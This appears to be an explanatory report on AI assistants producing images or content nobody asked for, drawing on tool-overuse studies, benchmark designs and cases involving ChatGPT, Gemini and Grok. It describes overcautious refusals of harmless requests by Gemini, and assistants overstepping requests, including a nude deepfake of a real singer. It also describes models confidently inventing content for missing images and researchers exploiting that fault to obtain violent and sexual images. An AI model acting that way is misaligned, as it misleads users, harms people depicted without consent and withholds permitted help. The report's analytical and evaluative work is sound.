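The Brazilian student's project suggests why this can still go wrong. An art director's feedback is mostly suggested changes, such as warmer light or a simpler background. A conversation containing a drawing and a list of improvements looks much like an editing request, even if the student plans to make every change by hand. This explanation is an inference, because no outsider has been able to read the conversation.

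In June 2026, users found a related fault. When they asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo without attaching one, it could produce a strange new picture. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT found generating disturbing images from a simple prompt*, OpenAI acknowledged that prompts referring to a missing image were part of the problem. The company said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the file instead.

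The fault varied between assistants. A reporter for Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* found that ChatGPT correctly pointed out the missing attachment, but invented a scene when given a blank white image to restore. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged, but invented pictures when there was no attachment at all. The reporter suspected that the wording of the viral prompt contributed, since it told the assistant to create an image and ask no questions. When asked about its picture, ChatGPT agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore. (Such an admission is itself generated text, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong.)

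These users did want an image, a repaired version of a particular photo. But the photo didn't exist, so the right reply was text, which makes this a borderline false trigger. Mentioning an attachment can therefore lead to a new image when there is nothing to edit, but this case doesn't show whether uploading a picture has the same effect when the user asks only for comments.

### Training that encourages tool use

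Research on tool overuse gives the best measurements of needless tool calls, but nearly all of it concerns tools such as calculators and search engines. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define overuse as calling a tool for a question that the model could have answered correctly without one. Let α be the share of all questions that the model can answer unaided, and β the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. The overuse rate is:

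O = α · β

For example, if a model can answer 80 of 100 questions unaided and calls a tool on 40 of those 80, α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the overuse rate is 0.4.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 30% for Mistral-7B. Qian and colleagues also tested XAgent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, on 50 problems that needed no tools. They told it to use tools only when necessary, but it used them 44 times, mostly to handle files.

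To reduce overuse, the researchers trained models on worked solutions that explained at each step whether a tool (running code, searching the web or asking the user) was necessary. Llama's overuse rate fell to 37.8% on GSM8K, but only from 35.6% to 35.2% on harder mathematics problems. Across all the tests, tool use fell by 24% on average and performance rose by 37%. The training did more than make models reluctant to use tools, since some called them more often on vague requests, where they appropriately asked what the user meant.

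Later studies found overuse in larger models too. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models on GSM8K problems that they could usually solve unaided. GPT-5.2 used a code tool about once in ten problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used it about once per problem. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had the tool. In a separate test where every available tool was irrelevant, the leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues found a far lower rate with randomly chosen tools, so the rate must depend heavily on the models and the tools available.

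In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models made too many tool calls on some tasks and too few on others, so a general preference for tools does not fully explain needless calls. Qwen3-8B, for example, made a needless call on 38.2% of arithmetic questions. A general warning against tool use is not enough to fix the problem. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and that prompts discouraging tool use also cut the calls that models needed on hard tasks.

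Zeng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When they rewarded only correct final answers, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. A correct answer still earned more than a wrong one, even after the maximum of 16 rounds. On three sets of mathematics problems, the penalty cut tool use from 5.1 rounds to 1.7 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

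They explain this with a condition for when calling a tool is worthwhile:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) · (extra cost of the tool)

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and any improvement in accuracy justifies a call. Similarly, if the threshold formula for images gives an unwanted picture no penalty, any chance that the user wants one justifies making it.

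These findings apply only partly to images. A language model calls an image generator with the same kind of message it sends to a calculator, so training that makes it more likely to call tools in general could also make it more likely to generate images. But in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the reward favored running code because code helped the model get the mathematics right. A picture of dough doesn't make an explanation of yeast more correct, so a reward for correctness does little to encourage adding one. The encouragement would have to come from elsewhere, such as human raters who prefer illustrated answers when they compare two replies, but this possibility is an inference.

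Research on tool overuse also mostly measures whether a model needed a tool, and seldom whether the user wanted the result. *OverAct* (2026) comes closer by asking people to rate 340 tool calls that went beyond what a task required. They rated 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. Most of the calls looked up extra information related to the request, so the figures may not apply to pictures. Different models also tended to make the same extra calls, which suggests that switching to another company's assistant may not help much.

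A better reward might not stop a model from choosing the wrong tool. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and was rewarded in training for gathering only the evidence it needed. Repeated calls for the same evidence fell from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls, but choosing the wrong tool remained the most common fault. An unrequested image is more like that fault than a repeated call. Training can also target the choice directly. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes a model that has to declare at the start of its first reply whether it will use tools, although its tool only zooms in on images.

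ChatUMM provides more direct evidence because its training concerns images. Like ILLUME-X, it learns from examples when to produce the token that starts an image. In the multi-turn conversations that Dai and colleagues constructed, the last reply always contains an image, sometimes followed by text. If the user uploads an image in the last turn, the reply is a new image. A model trained only on these endings would probably learn to end conversations with an image.

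ChatUMM's training included examples that discourage unrequested images. The researchers inserted unrelated turns, including text chat and questions about pictures, into the middle of some conversations, and added text-only conversations in a later stage. ChatUMM scored 84.6 on MMBench, a test of image understanding, close to the 85.0 of the model it was built from, so it kept its ability to answer questions about pictures. MMBench doesn't measure whether the model would add a picture to a conversation that didn't need one.

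## How can unrequested images be counted, and what do tests show?

No developer or researcher appears to have published figures on how often a deployed assistant generates unrequested images. The closest evidence comes from tests of related decisions, such as when people send each other photos and when a model should call a tool.

### Two error rates

The false-trigger rate is the share of turns in which the assistant makes an image, out of all turns in which the user did not want one. The missed-request rate is the share of turns in which the assistant makes no image, out of all turns in which the user wanted one. An assistant that never makes images has a false-trigger rate of zero but misses every request, so a test needs to report both rates.

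Even a low false-trigger rate can be noticeable, because most turns don't call for an image. Suppose 100 of 2,000 turns call for one. An assistant that catches 95% of them makes 95 wanted images. If it falsely triggers on 3% of the other 1,900 turns, it also makes 57 unwanted ones, so 37.5% of its 152 images are unrequested. A user who sends ten messages a day would get about two unrequested images a week.

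More generally, let q be the share of turns that call for an image, f the false-trigger rate and m the missed-request rate. The unrequested share of all images is:

f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + (1 − m)q]

The result depends heavily on q. If only 20 of the 2,000 turns called for an image, the same assistant's images would be 76% unrequested. If 1,000 did, the figure would be 3%. To get the share down to 5% in the original example, the assistant could make only five unwanted images in 1,900 turns, a false-trigger rate of about 0.26%. (All these numbers are illustrations. The true value of q is unknown, and it is probably much lower for an assistant that people use mainly for programming.)

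Researchers usually report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the assistant's images that were wanted, here 62.5%, and recall is the share of wanted images that the assistant made, here 95%. F1, which combines the two, would be about 75 out of 100.

The example assumes that users want exactly the images they ask for or clearly imply wanting. In a real count, evaluators have to record both what the user requested and what the user wanted, because an unrequested image that the user welcomes isn't a false trigger.

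### Predicting when people send photos

For *PhotoChat* (2021), researchers paired up crowd workers, told them to imagine they were talking to a friend, and showed one of them a photo. That person steered the conversation until it made sense to share the photo, which the software allowed only after five turns. The researchers then had models predict, after each turn, whether a photo would come next. In the test set, one did after 1,000 of the 7,748 turns.

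The best model, T5-3B, had a precision of 54.1% and a recall of 64.6%, or about 646 correct predictions and 548 false ones. Its false-trigger rate was only about 8%, but 46% of the photos it predicted came at the wrong moment. The researchers suspected that precision was low because photo turns were scarce.

Lee, Lee and colleagues later gave the task to general language models without training them on it (*Large Language Models can Share Images, Too!*, 2023). They published counts of both kinds of error for two early versions of ChatGPT. The correct predictions below are calculated from those counts, assuming one photo in each of their 968 conversations. The T5-3B row is calculated from that model's precision and recall.

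| Model | Correct predictions | False predictions | Missed photos | Share of predictions that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 646 | 548 | 354 | 46% |
| ChatGPT 0613 | 339 | 499 | 629 | 60% |
| ChatGPT 1106 | 375 | 758 | 593 | 67% |
| ChatGPT 1106, told to think step by step | 609 | 3,648 | 359 | 86% |

Telling the newer version to think step by step cut its missed photos by 39% but made its false predictions almost five times as common. This would have looked like an improvement in a test that reported only missed photos. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning about whether someone might share an image often leads a model to conclude that they would. That may no longer be true of current models, which developers train to reason before they answer.

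The choice of score also affects the result. Lee and colleagues' counts give ChatGPT 0613 an F1 of about 38 on turns with a photo. They report 65.6, which is higher than T5-3B's 58.9, because they averaged the F1 for those turns with the F1 for turns without a photo, which is easily high when photos are rare.

Some of the false predictions in these tests were probably reasonable, since the right moment to share a photo is subjective, as *PhotoChat* acknowledges. In one conversation, someone described statues on a beach in Spain and added, "They were really pretty." T5-3B predicted a photo at that point, but the person didn't share one until a few messages later.

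*MMDialog* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar decision using 1.08 million conversations from social media. At each step of a reply, a model had to predict whether the next element was text, an image or the end of the reply. On 10,000 test conversations, the Divter system scored an F1 of 71.8, and a system that retrieved existing text and images scored 82.7.

Their F1 score compares the order of text and images in the model's reply with the order in the real reply. If the real reply was one piece of text and the model adds an image after it, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the real reply was text followed by an image and the model leaves out the image, F1 is also 0.67. The score penalizes needless and missing images equally, so the published average doesn't show which error was more common.

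Feng and colleagues also built MMDialog around posts that contained images, so every conversation has at least one image, with an average of 2.59. *VDialogUE* (2023), a set of tests that uses both collections, describes the mix of turns with and without images as fairly even in MMDialog and heavily weighted towards text in PhotoChat. A high score on an even mix is weak evidence of how well an assistant will do when people mostly ask it for text. Both collections also record people chatting with each other, not asking an assistant for help.

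### Deciding whether to call a tool

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how well language models decide whether to call a tool. For each of 3,652 questions, a model can answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it can't answer. For example, if a user asks for a student's grades and the only tool is a database of other student records, the model should say that it can't help. The correct response is a tool call for 1,295 questions, a follow-up question for 1,062 and a statement that the model can't answer for 1,295.

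The models did poorly. Llama 3.1 70B had the best F1 among openly available models, at 37.8, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 64.6 on a smaller set of 300 questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call on 67% of the questions that came with no tool. But low scores didn't always come from too many calls. Qwen models often correctly avoided the tool but then answered directly or asked a question when they should have said they couldn't help.

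Ross and colleagues also found that training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When they trained a small model with added examples of when not to call a tool, its F1 rose from 29.7 to 48.1, but its accuracy on a separate test where a call was the right choice fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. A developer who measured only unrequested images could miss a similar decline in how well a model responds to real image requests.

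All these models are now old, but researchers still use When2Call, and *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses it as its main measure of tool decisions. For studying unrequested images, the test's biggest gap is that a direct answer is never correct. Ross and colleagues wanted to treat any direct answer as made up, so they removed every question that a knowledgeable model could answer without a tool. But someone who asks why bread dough has to rest needs a direct answer. A model could therefore score perfectly on When2Call and still add an unrequested image every time it answers a question like this.

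### Benchmarks of illustrated answers

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 score replies that mix text and images, but most can't detect unrequested images because every task calls for an image. *RAG-IGBench* (2025) excludes questions that text alone can answer. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) tests long conversations about images, but on image turns it instructs the model to generate one. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues treats a reply without images as invalid.

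*LLM-I* (2025) uses 30 tasks for which images are essential, partly because earlier benchmarks, it says, too often requested decorative ones. It also reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, sometimes gave a good score to a reply that described an image without making it. Software should therefore count the images, even if a model judges their quality.

*NoteVQA* (AllSpark Team, 2026) penalizes needless images. It contains 252 questions that people posted with a photo on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, such as whether a piece of jewellery is genuine. A judge model scores each illustrated answer from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, including whether the images are necessary and well placed and whether they repeat each other. Human-checked reference answers averaged 4.16 for necessity and placement, compared with 3.79 for answers from an AI agent. People kept 47 of the 252 reference answers text-only,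 so text alone can be the best reply even to a question about a photo.

However, the penalty is small. The four image qualities together make up 30% of the overall score, so necessity and placement, one of the four, counts for 7.5%. An answer that fell from 5 to 1 on it would lose 0.3 points out of 5 overall. The agent retrieves images from the web instead of generating them. The same model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the agent's answers and judged them.

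*NoteVQA* also includes a more objective check. The researchers wrote questions about the reference answers and had a model answer them with the images shown or removed. For questions designed to need an image, accuracy was 97.0% with the images and 20.7% without. For questions the text could answer, it was about 98% either way. A tester could use this method to identify images that add no information to a reply, but it would miss some unwanted images, because a picture can be informative and still be about something the user didn't care to know.

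*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 100 tasks that require a research report with charts and pictures. One score measures how well each figure fits the text, including whether it adds anything words couldn't easily convey. Among the eight systems that produced figures, this score ranged from 46.8 out of 100 for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 76.8 for the researchers' own agent running on Claude. The researchers concluded that current systems often favor decorative visuals over ones that support a claim. Because every task requires visuals, the test can identify poor figures but not cases where the user wanted none.

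*IntReal* (2026) includes a measure called "Quantity Compliance", which presumably penalizes a reply with too many or too few images. It would penalize a sixth picture in a five-step recipe, but it wouldn't measure whether the person wanted an illustrated recipe.

### A direct test

A direct test could use sets of messages that differ by only a word or two. Here is one set:

| What it tests | Message | Right reply |
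|---|---|---|
| No request | "Describe a Viking ship for my novel" | Text |
| Explicit request | "Draw a Viking ship for my novel" | Image |
| Ambiguous verb | "Create a Viking ship for my novel" | Depends on the labels |
| Earlier images | "Describe a Viking ship for my novel", after three requested pictures | Text |
| Prohibition | "Text only. Create a Viking ship for my novel" | Text |

Because the subject stays the same, a difference between two rows most likely comes from the wording or history. Paturi and colleagues paired their questions about weather tools for a similar reason. The row with earlier images also needs a comparison with an equally long text-only conversation, because length alone might affect the model.

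Tests should word the prohibition in several ways, such as "don't make an image" and "text only", because the word "image" could make an image more likely. Some tests should also place the prohibition ten messages earlier, to check whether the assistant still follows it.

The test would need messages on several hundred subjects. If an assistant makes unwanted images in response to 3% of 200 independent messages, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 5%. With 1,900 messages, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points. An assistant that made no unwanted images in 300 messages could still have a true rate of about 1%. Running each message several times is useful because the same assistant may make an image on one run and reply in text on the next, but a tester learns less from ten runs of one message than from ten different messages.

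If an assistant generates images through tool calls, a developer can count those calls in its logs. The count should include failed calls, because the model still attempted to generate an image. If the model generates images natively, the tester counts the images in the reply. Web images and charts drawn with code should each be counted separately.

This part of the test would measure the two error rates, but not the share of real images that are unrequested, because its mix of messages is artificial. A developer could measure that share by having people label a random sample of images from real conversations. With 500 images, the result would usually be within about four percentage points of the truth. A second sample, of replies without images, would show how often the assistant misses requests. Outside researchers don't have access to these conversations. They could ask volunteers to donate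 their own, though volunteers may use an assistant differently from other people.

Labellers should read each conversation only up to the assistant's reply, since an attractive picture might persuade them that the user wanted one. They could then judge whether the user asked for an image or clearly implied wanting one, and whether the user would have wanted one anyway. To collect some messages for which they already know the answer, researchers could give participants a private goal, such as getting a paragraph for a novel or a picture for its cover, and have them write to the assistant in their own words. However, people may state an assigned goal more clearly than they would state their own.

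### When the labellers disagree

Even careful labellers will probably disagree about "Create a Viking ship for my novel", because some novelists who type those words want a paragraph and others want a picture.

A majority vote hides disagreement about whether a message calls for a picture. If 40% of users would want one, a panel of five randomly chosen users would vote for a picture about 32% of the time, and the test would mark a text reply as an error. Dropping the disputed messages avoids this problem but removes the cases where an assistant is most likely to go wrong. Koh and colleagues dropped almost half of their prompts this way when they trained GILL's classifier.

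A better method is to keep the votes as fractions. Let wᵢ be the share of labellers who think the user wanted an image in turn i, and let dᵢ be 1 if the assistant made one and 0 if it didn't. The two rates become:

False-trigger rate = Σ dᵢ(1 − wᵢ) / Σ (1 − wᵢ)

Missed-request rate = Σ (1 − dᵢ)wᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If two of five labellers think the user wanted a picture, making one counts as 0.6 of a false trigger and replying in text counts as 0.4 of a missed request. When all the labellers agree, this method gives the ordinary error rates. A tester who thinks missing images are worse than unwanted ones can give missed requests more weight.

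A careless vote counts the same in a fraction as a real difference between users. Having the same people label some messages again a few weeks later would help to separate the two, because someone who changes their answer was probably unsure. Messages that explicitly prohibit images provide another check. Nearly everyone should agree that "text only" rules out a picture, so a labeller who often disagrees may have misunderstood the instructions.

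The assistant may also respond to a disputed message by asking what the user wants. The test should record this as a separate outcome, with a small penalty for the extra turn. Otherwise the test would treat the question as a text reply and count it as part of a missed request, even when asking was the best choice.

With fractional votes, no assistant that has to choose between text and an image can get a perfect score on disputed messages. If two of five labellers want a picture for the Viking ship message, replying with text is the better choice but still counts as 0.4 of an error. Testers should therefore publish the lowest possible total error next to each assistant's result, and separately report results for the messages on which all labellers agreed.

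## Why does a requested image sometimes show things nobody asked for?

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant to draw a lighthouse at dusk for a book cover. The assistant is right to make an image, but the image shows a couple kissing on the balcony, and the novel is about a keeper who lives alone. The couple is unrequested content, which is anything in a requested image that the user did not ask for. This reply would pass a test that only checked whether the assistant should have made an image.

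The chat model may have added the couple to the prompt, or the image generator may have drawn them without being told to. Developers also sometimes design their products to add particular things.

### Prompt rewriting

According to OpenAI's documentation, the chat model revises prompts "for improved performance", and developers can read the revised version in the revised_prompt field. In the example of a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, the original wording doesn't specify which animal is wearing the scarf, and the revised prompt puts it on the otter.

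The scarf has to go somewhere in the picture, so giving it to the otter settles an ambiguity in the request. The cute, friendly animals and the warm style are additions. Most people who want a cat hugging an otter would probably like these additions, but they would spoil a deadpan comic strip.

A developer can check the revised prompt to find out where a detail came from. If the revised prompt for the lighthouse mentions a couple, the chat model added them. If it doesn't, the generator probably did. This check isn't conclusive, because the image service may rewrite the prompt again. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana both rewrite prompts internally and don't reveal the new wording.

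Rewriting can hinder a user who knows exactly what they want. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. Each person used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people with DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58% of that improvement. About half of the improvement came from people adapting their prompts to the newer model, which is probably harder when GPT-4 keeps changing the wording without their knowledge.

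The researchers couldn't switch rewriting off completely in the comparison group, so its full effect may have been larger. However, they ran the experiment in December 2023, and copying a target is an unusual task. Someone with only a rough idea may welcome the extra detail. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a January 2026 revision of the research found that rewriting helps with some tasks and harms others.

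The same newsletter includes complaints about rewritten prompts that changed the people in a picture. In January 2024, a developer asked DALL-E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt reportedly made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could be left open. A month earlier, a researcher had extracted instructions from ChatGPT to specify ancestry and give different ancestries equal probability, which would explain such a rewrite. That rule reportedly disappeared from the system prompt in January 2024, and it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT works now.

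### Details the image generator adds

An image generator has to fill the whole frame, and it fills the parts the prompt doesn't describe with whatever usually goes with the subject. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives examples of objects no prompt mentioned. A bowl of apples may contain oranges, a horse may consistently come with a rider, and a street with cars may include pedestrians.

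A generator can also draw something that the prompt mentions but doesn't ask for. In Huang and colleagues' example, Gemini responded to "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" by drawing a coach and putting a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. The researchers wrote or assembled 698 prompts of this kind and ran them on eight image generators. In these prompts, the thing mentioned is part of a comparison, exists only in someone's thoughts, is out of view, or follows a word like "without". Depending on the generator, 41% to 73% of the images showed the thing in a way the prompt didn't call for.

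Those rates overstate the problem for ordinary prompts, because Huang and colleagues mostly kept prompts that Gemini had already gotten wrong at least once in three tries. Some of the generators are also no longer current. On prompts using "without", the three commercial generators made errors in at most 12% of images, compared with 34% to 64% for the open models. But every generator had an error rate of at least 32% on comparisons, and the commercial ones were no better than the open ones at keeping hidden objects out of view.

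In the open models, the researchers could look for a cause. The image-drawing part of the network attended almost as strongly to things merely mentioned in the prompt as to things requested, and less strongly to cue words such as "without" than to ordinary words. Rewriting the prompt first helped somewhat, mostly because the rewriter left out the word "tiger". Prompt rewriting can therefore remove unrequested content as well as add it. Developers may have had little reason to notice the fault, because common automatic measures of image quality scored pictures higher when they contained the tiger.

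Edits can also introduce changes nobody asked for. PetaPixel's *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model* (2026) explains that ChatGPT makes a new picture using the uploaded photo as a guide, though many people assume it retouches the photo itself. A police department in Maine made that mistake in 2025. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 keeps closer to the original. In PetaPixel's short trial, the first picture looked little like the man in the photo, and the second looked much more like him but garbled the lettering on his camera.

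The model redraws the whole picture, so a small request can change any part of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, observe that "add glasses" subtly alters a person's hair and skin, and that removing a sign can shift the lighting of a whole scene. They argue that this happens because editing models aren't explicitly trained to leave the rest of the picture alone. To test this, they had a second model compare each edit with the original and list any requested changes that were missing and any visible changes nobody had requested. They then trained an editing model to make fewer of both errors. Change outside the requested area fell by 8.4%, which suggests that the explanation is partly right and that most of the problem remains.

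### Gemini's historical scenes

Gizmodo (2024) reported that Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings in February 2024. Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of the app's responses were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

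In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people. It did this because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

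Google's aim was reasonable, because any realistic picture of a football player has to give the player some appearance, and the software must choose one if the user doesn't. But the word "Viking" already narrows the choice, and the tuning overrode what the request implied. Raghavan doesn't explain whether Google had tuned the image generator, the prompt rewriting, or both, so the case isn't clear evidence against prompt rewriting in particular.

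According to Popular AI, OpenAI also wrote in its March 2025 system card for image generation that it aimed to show a broader range of people than the most common demographics, that the results might not suit a particular culture or place, and that the model should follow a user's explicit preferences. A user who types only "Viking" has stated no explicit preference about ethnicity, so the rule about preferences alone wouldn't have prevented Google's mistake.

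### Grok's "spicy" videos

The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a reporter's test of Grok Imagine, a tool from Elon Musk's company xAI that makes pictures and turns them into short videos. In August 2025, the reporter asked for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, opened one in which she was clothed, and chose "spicy" from a menu of four video styles. The resulting video showed her topless, although the reporter had never asked for nudity.

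The reporter asked for a suggestive video by choosing "spicy", but the tool's behavior leaves it unclear whether that was also a request for nudity. The tool also removed most of the singer's clothes in several of the reporter's other clips, but some showed only suggestive movement. The still-image generator returned blank squares when the reporter explicitly asked for nude pictures. xAI had blocked nudity when a user asked for it in words, but the "spicy" setting could still produce it, even though the label didn't mention nudity.

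Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that this was "by design", according to Firstpost. xAI chose to include a "spicy" style in the menu, which partly supports her view. But xAI's policy banned pornographic images of real people, so the company may have intended the style for invented characters and failed to block it for real people. Either way, the nudity came from a product decision, and a clearer prompt from the reporter might not have prevented it.

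### Restoring a photo that isn't there

In the June 2026 fault, ChatGPT and Gemini departed more seriously from the request by inventing pictures when asked to restore a photo that was missing or blank. In Android Authority's trial, ChatGPT made this mistake only with a blank image and Gemini only with a missing one. When the image was missing, ChatGPT kept pointing that out, even when the reporter insisted that it was attached. One of Gemini's invented pictures was so disturbing that the outlet didn't publish it.

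The Indian Express reported that OpenAI added safeguards after security researchers exploited the fault to obtain violent and sexual images, and that it was also planning to have ChatGPT ask for the missing file.

The requests were to restore a photo, but there was no photo with anything in it to restore. When an assistant adds oranges to a requested bowl of apples, the request is valid and the user can ask for the oranges to be removed. An invented "restoration" can't be corrected this way because no part of it is right.

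*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed the images from questions in 20 subject areas and asked the questions anyway. On average, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. The researchers point out that a forgotten or failed upload would have the same effect, with no warning to the user.

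Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation. In training, a question about an image nearly always comes with the right image. Nothing in training therefore determines what the model should do when the image is missing. The researchers suggest that it behaves as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

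p(answer | question, no image) ≈ Σ p(answer | question, image) · p(image | question)

The sum is over possible images. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers as though it had seen an image of that kind. A request to restore a photo gives almost no clue to what the photo shows, which may be why the invented pictures were so varied.

To test the idea, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on the cases that ordinary training leaves out. They paired questions with blank or unrelated images and taught the models to point out the problem. Before this training, the models answered as if they had the right image 45% to 88% of the time. Afterwards they did so 3% to 18% of the time, and never with blank images. General training in refusing questions didn't have this effect, which supports the explanation. But the trained models also sometimes declined to answer questions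 about a suitable image, between 3.5% and 25% of the time across four training runs of one model.

Those two papers are about answering questions, and a model that draws could behave differently, but the evidence from image editing points the same way. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight research models on 1,050 pairs of requests, each with one possible edit and one impossible edit. One impossible request is to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with a single pond. None of the models turned down more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. The best editor completed 68.4% of the possible edits but turned down only 0.4% of the impossible ones, so being good at editing evidently doesn't make a model able to notice that an edit makes no sense.

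The researchers read the reasoning that five of the models wrote before drawing. In at least 96.8% of cases, the model went ahead without mentioning any problem. Sometimes it accepted the premise and planned the edit as if there were three ponds. At other times it quietly changed the request and dried out the only pond. A model asked to restore a missing photo has no nearby object to edit instead, so the invented pictures more likely come from accepting the premise.

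Telling the models that they could refuse had mixed results. One model, BAGEL, had refused none of the impossible requests and now refused 55%, but it also completed slightly fewer of the possible ones. The best editor refused only 5.2% of the impossible requests. Training on matched pairs of possible and impossible requests worked much better. A model that Shi and colleagues trained this way refused 93% of the impossible requests and only 0.8% of the possible ones, and it edited better than any of the original eight models.

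Researchers disagree about whether Gemini was right to return the blank image unchanged. In *SpotEdit*, Ghazanfari, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to return the picture unchanged when the object to be edited was missing, so Gemini did the right thing by their standard. GPT-4o failed in 72% to 92% of their cases by acting as if the missing object were there. Shi and colleagues count an unchanged picture as a failure, because the model should explain that the edit is impossible and make no image. Their standard is better for a chat assistant. A user who gets a white rectangle back may think that the restoration failed and try again, but if told that the file is blank, they would know to check their upload.

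### Filling in detail and overstepping

No request specifies every detail of an image. "A lighthouse at dusk" doesn't mention the color of the tower, the weather or the rocks, and having to specify them all would defeat the purpose of using a generator. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* counts any object outside the set that the prompt specifies as a hallucination, which, read strictly, would include the rocks. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a generator adds, but it can't distinguish helpful additions from those that overstep the request.

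A better check is whether someone who had read the conversation would be surprised to find the detail in the picture. The assistant should also weigh the harm of a wrong choice, using the same threshold as for making an image. It should include an optional detail only if the probability that the user wants it is above a / (a + b), where a is the harm of including an unwanted detail and b is the harm of leaving out a wanted one.

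Adding a background is usually part of fulfilling the request. If a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, something has to be behind it, and even plain white is a choice. An evening sky would be unsurprising. But if the user uploads their own photo of a lighthouse and asks only for the removal of a litter bin, the photo already specifies the background. Changing the sky would overstep, even if the new one were prettier. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, has a similar rule for objects, under which a model that adds a hat when the user only wanted a different smile fails to follow the instruction.

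The limit on edits still depends on what the request implies. A user who asks for a winter version of a photo would expect snow on the ground, though they never mentioned the ground.

An added person is more often a mistake, because most pictures are complete without one. A reader would expect pedestrians on a busy shopping street, but not the couple on the lighthouse, who change what the picture is about. When the assistant is unsure, it should usually leave people out, since a user who wants a couple can easily ask for one. In an edited photo of a real event, an extra person can also mislead later viewers about who was there.

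Real photo restoration is harder to judge because the task is to fill in what is missing. The model can safely guess at the wallpaper where damp has stained the wall in an old family portrait. But if the damp has destroyed a grandmother's face, any face the model draws will be invented, and her relatives may come to remember her by it. The assistant could repair the rest of the photo and leave the face alone, or draw a face and say clearly that it is invented.

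A request can occasionally imply nudity. A user who asks for a drawing of Michelangelo's *David* should expect a nude, because the statue is one. For a living person, unwanted nudity does so much more harm than leaving out nudity the user wanted that the assistant would need to be almost certain the request implies it. If the harm were 99 times as great, for example, the assistant would have to be more than 99% sure, and a menu item called "spicy" is not nearly enough evidence for that.

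Even knowing exactly what the user wants wouldn't be enough in the Grok case. The formula is based on the user's wishes, but most of the harm falls on the person in the video, who isn't in the conversation and hasn't consented. A sexual image of a real person made without their consent therefore oversteps even if the user explicitly asked for it, and preventing it requires a rule or output filter that doesn't depend on the request.

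## When does an image help a user who did not ask for one?

An unrequested image can help a user who would not think to ask for one. For example, someone who asks why the Moon has phases may not know that the answer is mostly geometry, so they may not think to ask for a diagram. A small diagram of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon would probably help them more than another paragraph.

### The argument for drawing unasked

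An unrequested image can help users who don't know to ask for one. Assistants gain new abilities every few months, so many users don't know what theirs can draw. A notice in the app could fix that, but users still wouldn't know which of their questions a picture would answer more clearly than text. To know that, they would already have to understand much of the subject.

Good human explainers don't wait to be asked for a picture. When a patient asks why their knee hurts, a physiotherapist may sketch the joint, and the patient is unlikely to feel that the physiotherapist overstepped.

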